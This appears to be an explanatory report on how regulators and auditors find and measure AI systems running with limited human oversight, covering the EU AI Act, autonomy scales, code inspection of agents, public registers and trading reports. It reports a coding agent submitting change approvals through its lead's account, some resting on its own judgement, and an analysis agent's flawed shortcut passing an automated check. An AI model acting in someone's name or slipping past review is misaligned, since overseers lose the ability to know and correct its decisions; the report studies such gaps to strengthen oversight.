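# Identifying, certifying and testing AI systems that operate with limited human oversight

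## What limited human oversight means, and why it is said to require more testing

An AI system operates with limited human oversight when most of its decisions take effect without anyone having had a realistic chance to change them. Human oversight means people's ability to understand, watch, correct and stop a system while it is in use. Systems with limited oversight can be AI agents, which use tools to pursue a goal and choose the steps themselves, software that makes automated decisions about people, or physical machines such as vehicles. Regulators and auditors have to find these systems, judge whether they have been tested enough, and check that they still do only what they were approved to do.

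Some systems are openly designed to operate with limited human oversight. A driverless taxi, for example, has nobody behind the wheel. Staff in a control room may watch a fleet and help a car that has stopped, but nobody approves lane changes or braking, and nobody could in the time available.

Suppose that a benefits office buys a system that recommends granting or refusing each application, and names an officer to review every recommendation. The officer formally makes each decision, but receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The officer cannot see how the system reached its result, has to write a justification only when disagreeing with it, and ends up approving everything. This is nominal oversight, in which an organisation assigns a person to review decisions but that person lacks the time, knowledge or authority to change outcomes. The applicants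 depend on the software about as much as the taxi's passengers do, although every file records a human decision.

The benefits office is the harder case for an auditor because its paperwork looks right. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that cite an organisational chart as proof of human oversight and assume this is enough.

### Where the human stands

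Three terms for the position of the human recur throughout the field. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a panel called the High-Level Expert Group on AI, use all of them:

- **Human-in-the-loop** means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The experts added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human-on-the-loop** means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation. In everyday use the term usually suggests a supervisor who watches while the system acts, and who steps in when something looks wrong.
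- **Human-in-command** means that people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it at all.

The taxi has, at most, a human on the loop. The benefits office would describe its officer as a human in the loop, and it could defend that description under the definition, since the officer can formally reject any recommendation. The definition is weak because it requires only an opportunity to intervene, even if nobody is in a position to take it. Finer scales with numbered levels of autonomy have the same problem if the person assigning the level looks only at the design.

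Autonomy also differs from capability. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person's involvement, while capability is how well it can do difficult things. A powerful language model that drafts contracts for a lawyer who rewrites every clause is highly capable but has little autonomy. A simple fraud model that blocks card payments in a fraction of a second can do only one thing, but does it without supervision. Knowing that an organisation uses one of the strongest models available therefore reveals little about how closely anyone supervises it. European law partly separates the two ideas. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

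### The 2019 rule

The expert group's non-binding guidelines contain the best-known statement of the idea that less supervision calls for more testing. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The first of the text's seven requirements for trustworthy AI is human agency and oversight. This section states that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over an AI system, the more extensive its testing and the stricter its governance must be. *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a policy brief from the European think tank cep, repeats the part about testing in nearly the same words.

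A reviewer who does the job properly catches some of a system's errors before they reach anyone. Without the reviewer, those errors go through. To keep harm from increasing, the system must make fewer errors, and someone has to show by testing that it does. The amount of testing needed depends on how often the system errs and what share of its errors the reviewer used to catch. Stricter governance addresses the risks that remain after testing, for instance by capping the sums a system may pay out or by making a named manager answerable for the system.

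The opening condition, "other things being equal", greatly limits where the rule applies. A spam filter runs with almost no oversight, but nobody thinks it needs the testing that an insulin pump gets, because a mistake does little harm and the user can retrieve the message from a folder. The rule can be used to compare the same system under closer or looser supervision, but not to rank two systems whose errors differ in harm, in number or in how easily someone can undo them.

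The rule also depends on how much oversight people can exercise in practice. If the officer at the benefits office cannot change outcomes, the office should test its system almost as though the officer were not there. If it counts the officer as a safeguard, it will test too little and may end up with less protection than the taxi company, whose engineers never had a reviewer to rely on.

The expert group did not say how to measure oversight or testing, or how much more testing a given reduction in oversight requires. In July 2020 it followed the guidelines with the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers, which does not specify an amount either. A company that drops its reviewers can therefore claim to have followed the rule whether it runs 10% more test cases or a hundred times as many.

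Testing may not be able to replace oversight, because testers try only the situations that somebody thought of, while a person on the spot may notice one that nobody did. On the other hand, human reviewers get tired and tend to defer to the machine, problems that a test suite doesn't have. The rule that less oversight requires more testing is probably right in direction, but it is a panel's judgement and doesn't specify how much testing a regulator should consider enough.

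### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turns part of this thinking into law. It divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An organisation that builds a system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

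A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways this can happen. The deployer may put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modify such a system, or change the intended purpose of a system that is not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An office might do the last of these by using a general-purpose chatbot to decide who qualifies for benefits. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies for the system, including the context and conditions of use.

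The Act attaches its strictest duties to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I and needs a third-party assessment under those laws. A medical device is a typical example. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive areas. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* summarises these as including employment, education, law enforcement, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Annex III also lists decisions on eligibility for public benefits. A provider can keep an Annex III system out of the high-risk category by documenting that it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk.

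Under the draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it cannot change the system's purpose or area of use. A tool that ranks job applicants is ordinarily high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application. A coding agent that changes a shop's website overnight without supervision ordinarily is not. A regulator looking for systems with limited oversight therefore cannot just check the high-risk ones, because some of those are closely supervised and many unsupervised systems are not classified as high-risk.

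Once a system is high-risk, oversight becomes compulsory. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and its context. The provider may build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

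- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

As an extra safeguard, deployers of systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

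Article 14 imposes no general duty to review each decision. A system that acts alone can satisfy it if people can follow what the system is doing, step in and stop it, and if that is adequate to the risk. The article also treats oversight as a safeguard against risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which is close to the logic of the 2019 rule in reverse. But the article does not let a provider leave out the means of oversight by offering more test results instead.

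The benefits office's problem falls mostly to the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not mention time, though one could argue that an officer with 72 seconds per file lacks support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that providers have the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, and they call the division of responsibility asymmetric. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it does not control how many files the officer gets.

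These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products under Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed the dates because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not ready on time. Road vehicles and aircraft stay largely outside this timetable because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group.

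A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The benefits office could therefore install its system in 2026 and run it for nearly four years before Article 14 applied, if nobody redesigned it, and a private company could do so for longer.

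### The vocabulary of assurance

Four terms for checking a system are easy to confuse. An audit examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria, and is done by someone independent enough to report what they find. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Under the AI Act, these are the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is official recognition that a certifying or testing body is competent to do such work.

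Accreditation is therefore evidence about the examiner, and only indirectly about any AI system the examiner has passed. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an independent body in the conformity assessment, so the provider of the benefits system could complete the assessment without anyone outside the company looking at the system.

These definitions determine the order of work for a regulator or auditor. The first step is to find the system, which under nominal oversight requires checking what reviewers actually do as well as what the organisational chart shows. The second is to state the system's purpose and limits, because testers cannot tell a right output from a wrong one until they know what the system is for. Testing comes next, in proportion to the stakes and the actual oversight. Certification follows testing because a certificate is only as reliable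 as the tests behind it, and it covers only the system and purpose that the assessors examined. The last step is to check the system in use, since both the system and its purpose can change. Under Article 3, a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee is a substantial modification if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A high-risk system that undergoes such a modification needs a new conformity assessment.

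## Measuring how much oversight a system receives

To apply the 2019 rule, an auditor needs a way to measure oversight. Researchers have proposed judging it from a system's design, its code or the working conditions of the people who supervise it. These methods can give different results for the same system.

### The claims agent

Suppose a health insurer buys an AI agent from a software company to handle claims for medical costs. The software company is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. The agent uses a language model to read each invoice and the medical documents that came with it. It looks up the policy and earlier claims, choosing for itself which records to open. It then pays the claim, refuses it, or queries it by sending a letter or e-mail to the policyholder or the clinic asking for more information. The agent has tools for searching the insurer's records, sending messages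 and ordering payments. It cannot browse the internet or run its own code.

The agent makes 1,000 decisions a day. It may send queries and pay up to €1,000 per claim on its own, but a person must approve larger payments and all refusals.

| Action | Decisions per day | Who approves it | Can the insurer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay up to €1,000 | 800 | Nobody | Mostly, by reclaiming the money |
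| Send a query | 100 | Nobody | It can send a correction, but the delay remains |
| Pay more than €1,000 | 20 | Senior handler | Mostly, though a large sum is harder to reclaim |
| Refuse | 80 | Claims handler | Yes, if the policyholder appeals, but the patient may have gone without treatment |

The senior handler spends three hours a day on the 20 large payments, or nine minutes each, and opens the full file. The claims handler has one hour for 80 refusals, or 45 seconds each. This handler sees the agent's short summary and can approve the refusal or send the claim back.

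Only the head of claims may stop the agent, with a switch that halts all its work at once. At night the agent keeps paying small claims and sending queries, while an on-call engineer with no knowledge of claims holds the switch. A rule in the insurer's older claims software also closes a claim unpaid if nobody answers a query within 30 days. It closes about 15 claims a day.

The agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, and 900 of them take effect without anyone seeing them first, so it operates with limited human oversight. If 45 seconds is too short to judge a refusal, nobody could realistically have changed 980 of the decisions.

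### Five levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the best-known autonomy scale for agents. It treats autonomy as a property of an agent's design and names each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request | The whole plan, and every action before it happens |
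| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking for advice | Can pause it, comment and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Asks only when stuck or before consequential actions | Can approve or reject, and set in advance what needs approval |
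| L5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Can read the activity logs and use an emergency off switch |

To show that the level is a design choice, Feng and colleagues follow one agent through all five levels, keeping the model, the tools and the task the same. The task is to write a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At L1 the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents. At L4 the agent does the research and interrupts the user only for things like a password or a decision on the report's format. At L5 it simply delivers the report.

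The claims agent fits L4 because it acts alone except where the insurer requires approval. The fit is slightly awkward, since the scale defines the user as whoever makes the initial request. The policyholder makes that request but has no control over the agent, and the handlers who approve the agent's work did not request it. An auditor therefore has to treat the insurer's staff as the user for the scale to make sense. Under this definition, the user can also be another AI system, so an L4 rating alone does not establish that a human approves anything.

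Feng and colleagues also suggest finding an agent's level by experiment. A tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it fails, the tester reruns it while giving approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. This measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much oversight it receives. An agent that settled every test insurance claim alone would be rated L5 even if the insurer using it checked every payment. The procedure is also hard to reconcile with their own argument that autonomy is separate from capability. The level an agent was designed for is more useful to an auditor and could be the basis for a certificate that caps its autonomy.

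### Reading oversight from the code

A developer's description of an agent may be wrong or out of date, so it helps to check the software itself. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes inspecting the orchestration code, which connects a language model to its tools and determines when it must stop or ask for input. This inspection doesn't require running the agent, which saves money and avoids any harm the agent might do during a test.

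The method was developed on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. The inspector scores five of an agent's attributes as showing lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two of them, actions and environment, concern the agent's possible impact, and the other three concern oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools chosen in advance | Can run any code |
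| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | An isolated container that protects the host computer | Access to both the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | A fixed sequence of steps | A flexible sequence with a limit | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

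The inspector checks particular settings for each attribute. For human involvement, the setting is `human_input_mode`, which can be ALWAYS, TERMINATE or NEVER. An application whose agents have different values for this setting gets a middle score. For orchestration, the inspector checks whether the developer capped the number of rounds or automatic replies, and counts a missing cap as higher autonomy.

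Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications and agreed on consensus scores. Eight scored highest for actions, seven scored highest for environment, and seven never consulted the user. All ten had some logging or display. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, so the people who choose a framework's defaults may influence oversight in many products at once. Composio's developers, however, had overridden the default so that code ran outside the protective container.

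Reading code still involves judgement. The three raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well on orchestration (0.67) and human involvement (0.65), but poorly on actions (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. Two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one sub-agent that involved a person while the others ran alone. The raters' consensus scores for autonomy in human involvement were highest for Dream Team and lowest for GraphRAG, presumably because the person was a fallback in Dream Team and the main source of input in GraphRAG. The sample was only ten applications, five picked for popularity and five for significance, so the results are weak evidence about agents in general.

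The claims agent would look closely supervised under this method. It has a fixed set of tools, runs in a closed environment, asks a person for approval before some actions and keeps logs. If its developers also capped the steps it may take on each claim, it would score lower or middle on every attribute. A reviewer could tell from the settings which actions need approval, but not that they make up only a tenth of the agent's decisions.

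Code also cannot show whether anyone reads the approval prompts. Cihon and colleagues exclude users' needs and competence from their method, and they note that an AutoGen agent set to ALWAYS may continue after a delay if it has an automatic reply. Prompts also may not cover every route to an action. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, inspected 157 open-source agent projects and found 123 in which an action checked in one mode might be reachable through another, such as an automatic mode. They treat these as places to investigate, not confirmed flaws.

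People probably do not read every prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper, analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

A system's settings and records can show that every change was properly approved without showing whether a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines software changes at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji was technical lead. Each change needed approval from an account other than its author's and a passing automatic check before it could enter the main version. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 changes outside routine bot updates met both conditions, but 71 of them rested only on approvals that a coding agent had submitted through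 Manji's account. Some of the approvals the agent submitted carried decisions Manji had made, while others rested on the agent's own assessment, and no record shows which were which.

This was one small company, but other developers may have even less evidence to offer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who work with coding agents. Of these, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, but only 20% logged or audited what the agents did.

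### What the reviewer needs

An auditor therefore has to look at the reviewer as well as the software. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, sets out four conditions for effective oversight, based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents.

- **Knowledge** means understanding what the system can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
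- **Observation** means being able to see and interpret the system's intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final output.
- **Control** means being able to direct how the system works, for instance by restricting its tools or forbidding certain actions.
- **Timely intervention** means being able to pause, correct, reverse or stop the system before an error grows.

Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. Someone who doesn't know what a system is doing, or what its mistakes look like, can't tell when to stop it. But Passi and Singh found that developers tend to provide means of intervention, and sometimes control, while neglecting knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

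Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check, and a reviewer who saw only the results would have approved it too. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they examined the agent's steps.

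Recording every step is not enough if nobody can digest the record. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Such a system could score well on observability in a code inspection while giving its user little chance to observe it in practice.

At the insurer, the senior handler has the full file and nine minutes, which is probably enough to observe the agent's work and intervene. Suppose the senior handler was also trained on the agent's typical errors, while the claims handler was given only a guide to the screen. The claims handler then lacks knowledge, cannot observe anything the agent left out of its summary, and has 45 seconds to intervene. Both handlers can reject individual decisions, but neither can change the agent's rules, so even the senior handler's control is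 incomplete.

Some remedies fall to the provider and others to the deployer, as with the duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. The software company could show the relevant medical documents beside each proposed refusal, but only the insurer can give the handler more time.

The four conditions have no scoring scale, and the fieldwork does not establish how much each one helps reviewers catch errors. The conditions are more useful for identifying weak oversight than for proving that oversight works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the results directly, including whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether the system recovers.

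### One level, or one for each action

A single level can hide large differences within a system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five-level scale to 30 widely used agents and found that most operated across a range of levels. A chat product could be at L1 in ordinary conversation and between L3 and L5 during extended research. People building an agent on a business platform might approve each part of its design, but once in use the agent could run at L5 whenever an e-mail arrived or a database changed. Some products asked for approval only before risky steps such as payments. Four of the 30 had no documented way for users to stop them, although the scale requires an off switch even at L5.

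Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, discuss the criticism that scales of autonomy tend to assume a single loop of observing, deciding and acting, with the human either inside or outside it. These scales focus on who decides and neglect whether that person still understands the situation. Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight in a narrower sense, which includes reviewing results afterwards. If the insurer checked a sample of small payments every month, it could find and correct errors, but the agent's level on an autonomy scale would stay the same.

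One reply is to describe an agent along more dimensions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes profiles that combine autonomy with efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Such a profile describes the agent more fully, but it would still not separate the claims agent's refusals from its small payments.

Scoring each type of action does separate them, and it matches how some researchers think oversight should work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends adjusting human involvement to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes only logging agents' low-risk reading, but requiring fresh approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

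| What is scored | Share of decisions | Level by design | Oversight in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agent | 100% | L4 | Varies by action |
| Pay up to €1,000 | 80% | L5 | Nobody reviews individual payments |
| Send a query | 10% | L5 | Nobody reviews individual queries |
| Pay more than €1,000 | 2% | L4 | Probably effective |
| Refuse | 8% | L4 | Probably nominal |

The claims agent's overall rating of L4 suggests that a human approves its decisions, but that is true of only 10% of them, and the approval is probably effective for only 2%. This difference can affect how strictly an organisation treats the agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) assigns L3 and L4 to a medium risk tier and L5 to a high one, before considering twelve other risk dimensions. The claims agent would count as medium on this part of the assessment, although 90% of its decisions are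 made at L5.

However, a high level is not always a problem. A mistaken payment of €200 costs the insurer little, while a mistaken refusal may leave a patient without treatment. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approves it, so an auditor should record reversibility separately. The insurer could use the claims agent's separate scores to make an easy improvement. If the senior handler spent one of the three hours on refusals, each refusal would get 90 seconds instead of 45, and each large payment would still get six minutes.

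Scoring by action can still miss harm caused by a combination of actions that each look acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. The claims agent's queries look harmless, but 15 claims a day close unpaid because nobody answered a query. To the policyholder this is much the same as a refusal, yet no handler has approved it. The agent might also settle a €1,800 invoice in two payments of €900 if the software applied the limit to each payment instead of the whole claim. An auditor should therefore also list the outcomes that matter, such as a claim closing unpaid, and check who could have stopped each one on every route to it.

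## Finding systems through registers, notices and mandatory reports

An auditor can score a system's oversight only after learning that the system exists. The easiest way to learn this is to require the organisation that built or uses the system to disclose it. Lawmakers have tried public registers, inventories of government software, notices to regulators and reports on individual transactions. These methods differ in who files and in how much a filing reveals about human involvement. In most of them, the organisation itself judges whether it has to file.

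### The EU database

The AI Act requires the European Commission to run a central database of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Article 71* page, providers enter data about their systems, while deployers enter data only if they are public bodies or act for one. Annex VIII lists the database's contents in three parts.

| Filing | Who files | What it reveals about human involvement |
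|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | Provider | The purpose, an outline of how the system works and usually the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures |
| System exempted under Article 6(3) | Provider | The purpose and the legal condition for the exemption |
| Use by a public body | The public body | Summaries of its impact assessments, which may mention oversight |

Filers do not have to report how many decisions take effect without review, how many reviewers there are or how long they have. The benefits office from the first section would have to file, and it might mention in its summary that an officer approves each recommendation, but it would not have to disclose that the officer has 72 seconds for each one.

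The public can read most entries. According to the test version of the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, only supervisory authorities can see certain security-relevant systems.

The claims agent would probably not appear in the database, because in health insurance Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing, not settling claims. The software company would have to register the agent if it also sold it as a tool for setting premiums. A regulator searching the database could therefore find a premium calculator whose every result an actuary checks, but miss an agent that makes 900 decisions a day on its own.

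There is also little to search at the end of 2026. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission would set up the register only in the second half of 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but not the duty to register, which is in Section 5. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore lists the duty as formally applicable from 2 August 2026. A company could argue that it has nothing to register yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1 and do not apply until December 2027.

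Even a working database will miss private companies' older systems, which the Act leaves out unless their design changes significantly. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the recitals apply this design-change test to each type and model. That suggests a provider could keep selling an unchanged model after the deadline without registering it.

### Systems that providers exempt

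Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system as not high-risk even though its use is on the Annex III list. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) sets out the four conditions, of which the system must meet at least one. The provider must intend it to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result;
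- prepare for an assessment that Annex III covers.

The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate their characteristics or behaviour automatically.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret the conditions narrowly and treat the list as complete, so a provider cannot qualify for the exemption by arguing more generally that its system is harmless. But a provider whose system meets a condition does not have to show separately that the risk is low.

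In some of the draft's examples, a small difference in what a tool does determines whether it is exempt. A tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications listed by a recruiter may be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but it is not exempt if it works out the qualifications itself from a general description. Software that extracts data from CVs or schedules interviews can be exempt, while software that ranks the candidates is high-risk.

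As the first section explained, the draft does not let a provider avoid high-risk status just by adding a human. But Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes that human involvement can help show that a system meets one of the four conditions. For example, if a manager writes a promotion evaluation and software then flags biased wording in it, the software is improving a completed task because the manager has already written the evaluation. The provider has to show what the person does, and naming a reviewer is not enough.

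Dividing a system into parts should not secure an exemption either. Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft, authorities would assess connected systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. This includes agents that coordinate linked actions. A provider could not split a hiring agent into a CV reader, a scorer and a scheduler, then exempt the reader and the scheduler as unrelated to the score. Hogan Lovells sees some room for exempting strictly procedural functions, particularly if the provider puts them into service independently.

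These are still draft positions. According to Legal 500, the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Providers still have to register the systems they exempt. The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have removed this duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that industry largely welcomed the proposed removal, while civil society groups and some legislators saw a possible enforcement loophole. In the final regulation, the European Union calls registration of these systems crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortens the form by deleting points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B.

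Point 7 was a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and point 9 listed the member states where the provider had made it available. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the cuts will make it hard to track systems across member states. A national authority will no longer be able to use this part of the database to list the exempted systems on its own market. The provider must still write a full assessment before selling the system or putting it into service, and national authorities can request it.

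The exempted systems may be the most useful part of the database for finding nominal oversight. Under each of the four conditions, the provider more or less asserts that the real judgement is made outside its software, usually by a person. An authority can check this, for example by listing the exempted CV readers and asking employers how often recruiters open the original CVs. If recruiters almost never do, the authority could treat the software as part of the decision. Since the deletion of point 7, however, the authority has to request each provider's reasoning separately, and journalists and researchers may not see it at all.

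### Inventories of government systems

The US federal inventory covers AI systems that the government uses. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year, send the list to the office and publish a version of it. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The entries describe uses, so two agencies that buy the same product for different work report it separately. A list of uses suits an auditor better than a list of products, because the same software can be closely supervised in one agency and unsupervised in another.

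Agencies must also identify high-impact uses, in which the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These uses require testing before deployment, an impact assessment and suitable human oversight, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Whether a use counts as high-impact therefore depends partly on how much staff rely on the output. Where oversight is nominal, an agency may sincerely but wrongly believe that its officers decide for themselves, and so conclude that the output is not a principal basis.

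The UK's national register requires more detail about the human role. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record covers how the tool fits into the decision, what information it gives staff, how often they use it, what people decide or review, what training they receive and how someone can appeal.

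Knowing both the volume and the human role is valuable. If the benefits office were British and reported 400 recommendations a day and one reviewing officer, a reader could work out the 72 seconds per recommendation without visiting the office. But the form doesn't require the number of reviewers, so a department could describe the review accurately and still leave readers unable to do the calculation.

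Departments have also been slow to publish records. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that they had published only 33 by January of that year. Readers cannot tell from a register this short whether the government uses few such tools or has failed to report them.

### Algorithmic trading

Financial regulators in the EU have the most developed system for telling machine decisions from human ones. Under MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, trading counts as algorithmic only if a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or in what quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". Software that only passes orders on to an exchange does not count.

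Article 17 requires an investment firm that trades in this way to notify the regulator in its home country and the regulator of each trading venue where it does so as a member or participant. The home regulator may then ask for details of the firm's strategies, trading limits, main risk controls and system testing. Firms that use high-frequency techniques must also keep time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancelled ones.

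The notice identifies the firm. A supervisor can find individual machine decisions in transaction reports, which firms must send by the end of the next working day. Delegated Regulation 2017/590 sets the format, which has one field for the code of the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the firm and another for the code of the person or algorithm responsible for execution.

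Suppose that Marie Durand, an invented trader at a Paris firm, decides that the firm should buy 50,000 shares and leaves an algorithm to divide the purchase into small orders. The report on one of the resulting transactions would include these two entries:

| Field | Entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Investment decision within firm | FR19840312MARIEDURAN | Durand decided to buy |
| Execution within firm | SLICER07 | An algorithm decided how to carry out the purchase |

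Durand's identifier combines a country code, her date of birth and the first five letters of each name. The firm chooses the algorithm's identifier, which must be unique to a set of software code or a trading strategy and stay the same whenever the firm uses it. If an algorithm's identifier appeared in both fields, the firm would be reporting that an algorithm had chosen the investment and carried out the trade. A supervisor can filter millions of reports for that combination, or for all of one algorithm's trades on the day of a price crash.

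The method is weaker when people and machines share a decision, because the firm reports whichever had primary responsibility, using criteria it sets in advance. If a model proposes trades and Durand approves each one with a click, the firm could report her as the decision-maker. But the reports also include times, so if they show Durand making 3,000 separate investment decisions in an afternoon, the supervisor has good reason to ask what part she played in them.

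The same two fields would help an auditor at the health insurer. Reports on the 800 small payments would carry the agent's code, while reports on the 80 refusals would carry the claims handler's. If the auditor sorted the refusals by time, they would see that these were about 45 seconds apart, and could start asking questions without first having to find out that the insurer used an agent.

Another strength is that firms file a transaction report whether or not they think they trade algorithmically. To hide an algorithm, a firm has to falsely enter a person's name where the algorithm should be identified. If a reporting duty covers only automated systems, the firm can hide the algorithm by filing nothing.

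### When employers decide whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, shows how often organisations may file nothing. It covers automated hiring and promotion tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

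The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined the key phrase narrowly. A tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition and do not have to report their decision. An employer whose recruiters are supposed to give a score the same weight as the CV and the cover letter can conclude that the law does not apply. If the recruiters in fact open only the 50 highest-scoring applications, the employer's public documents would not show this.

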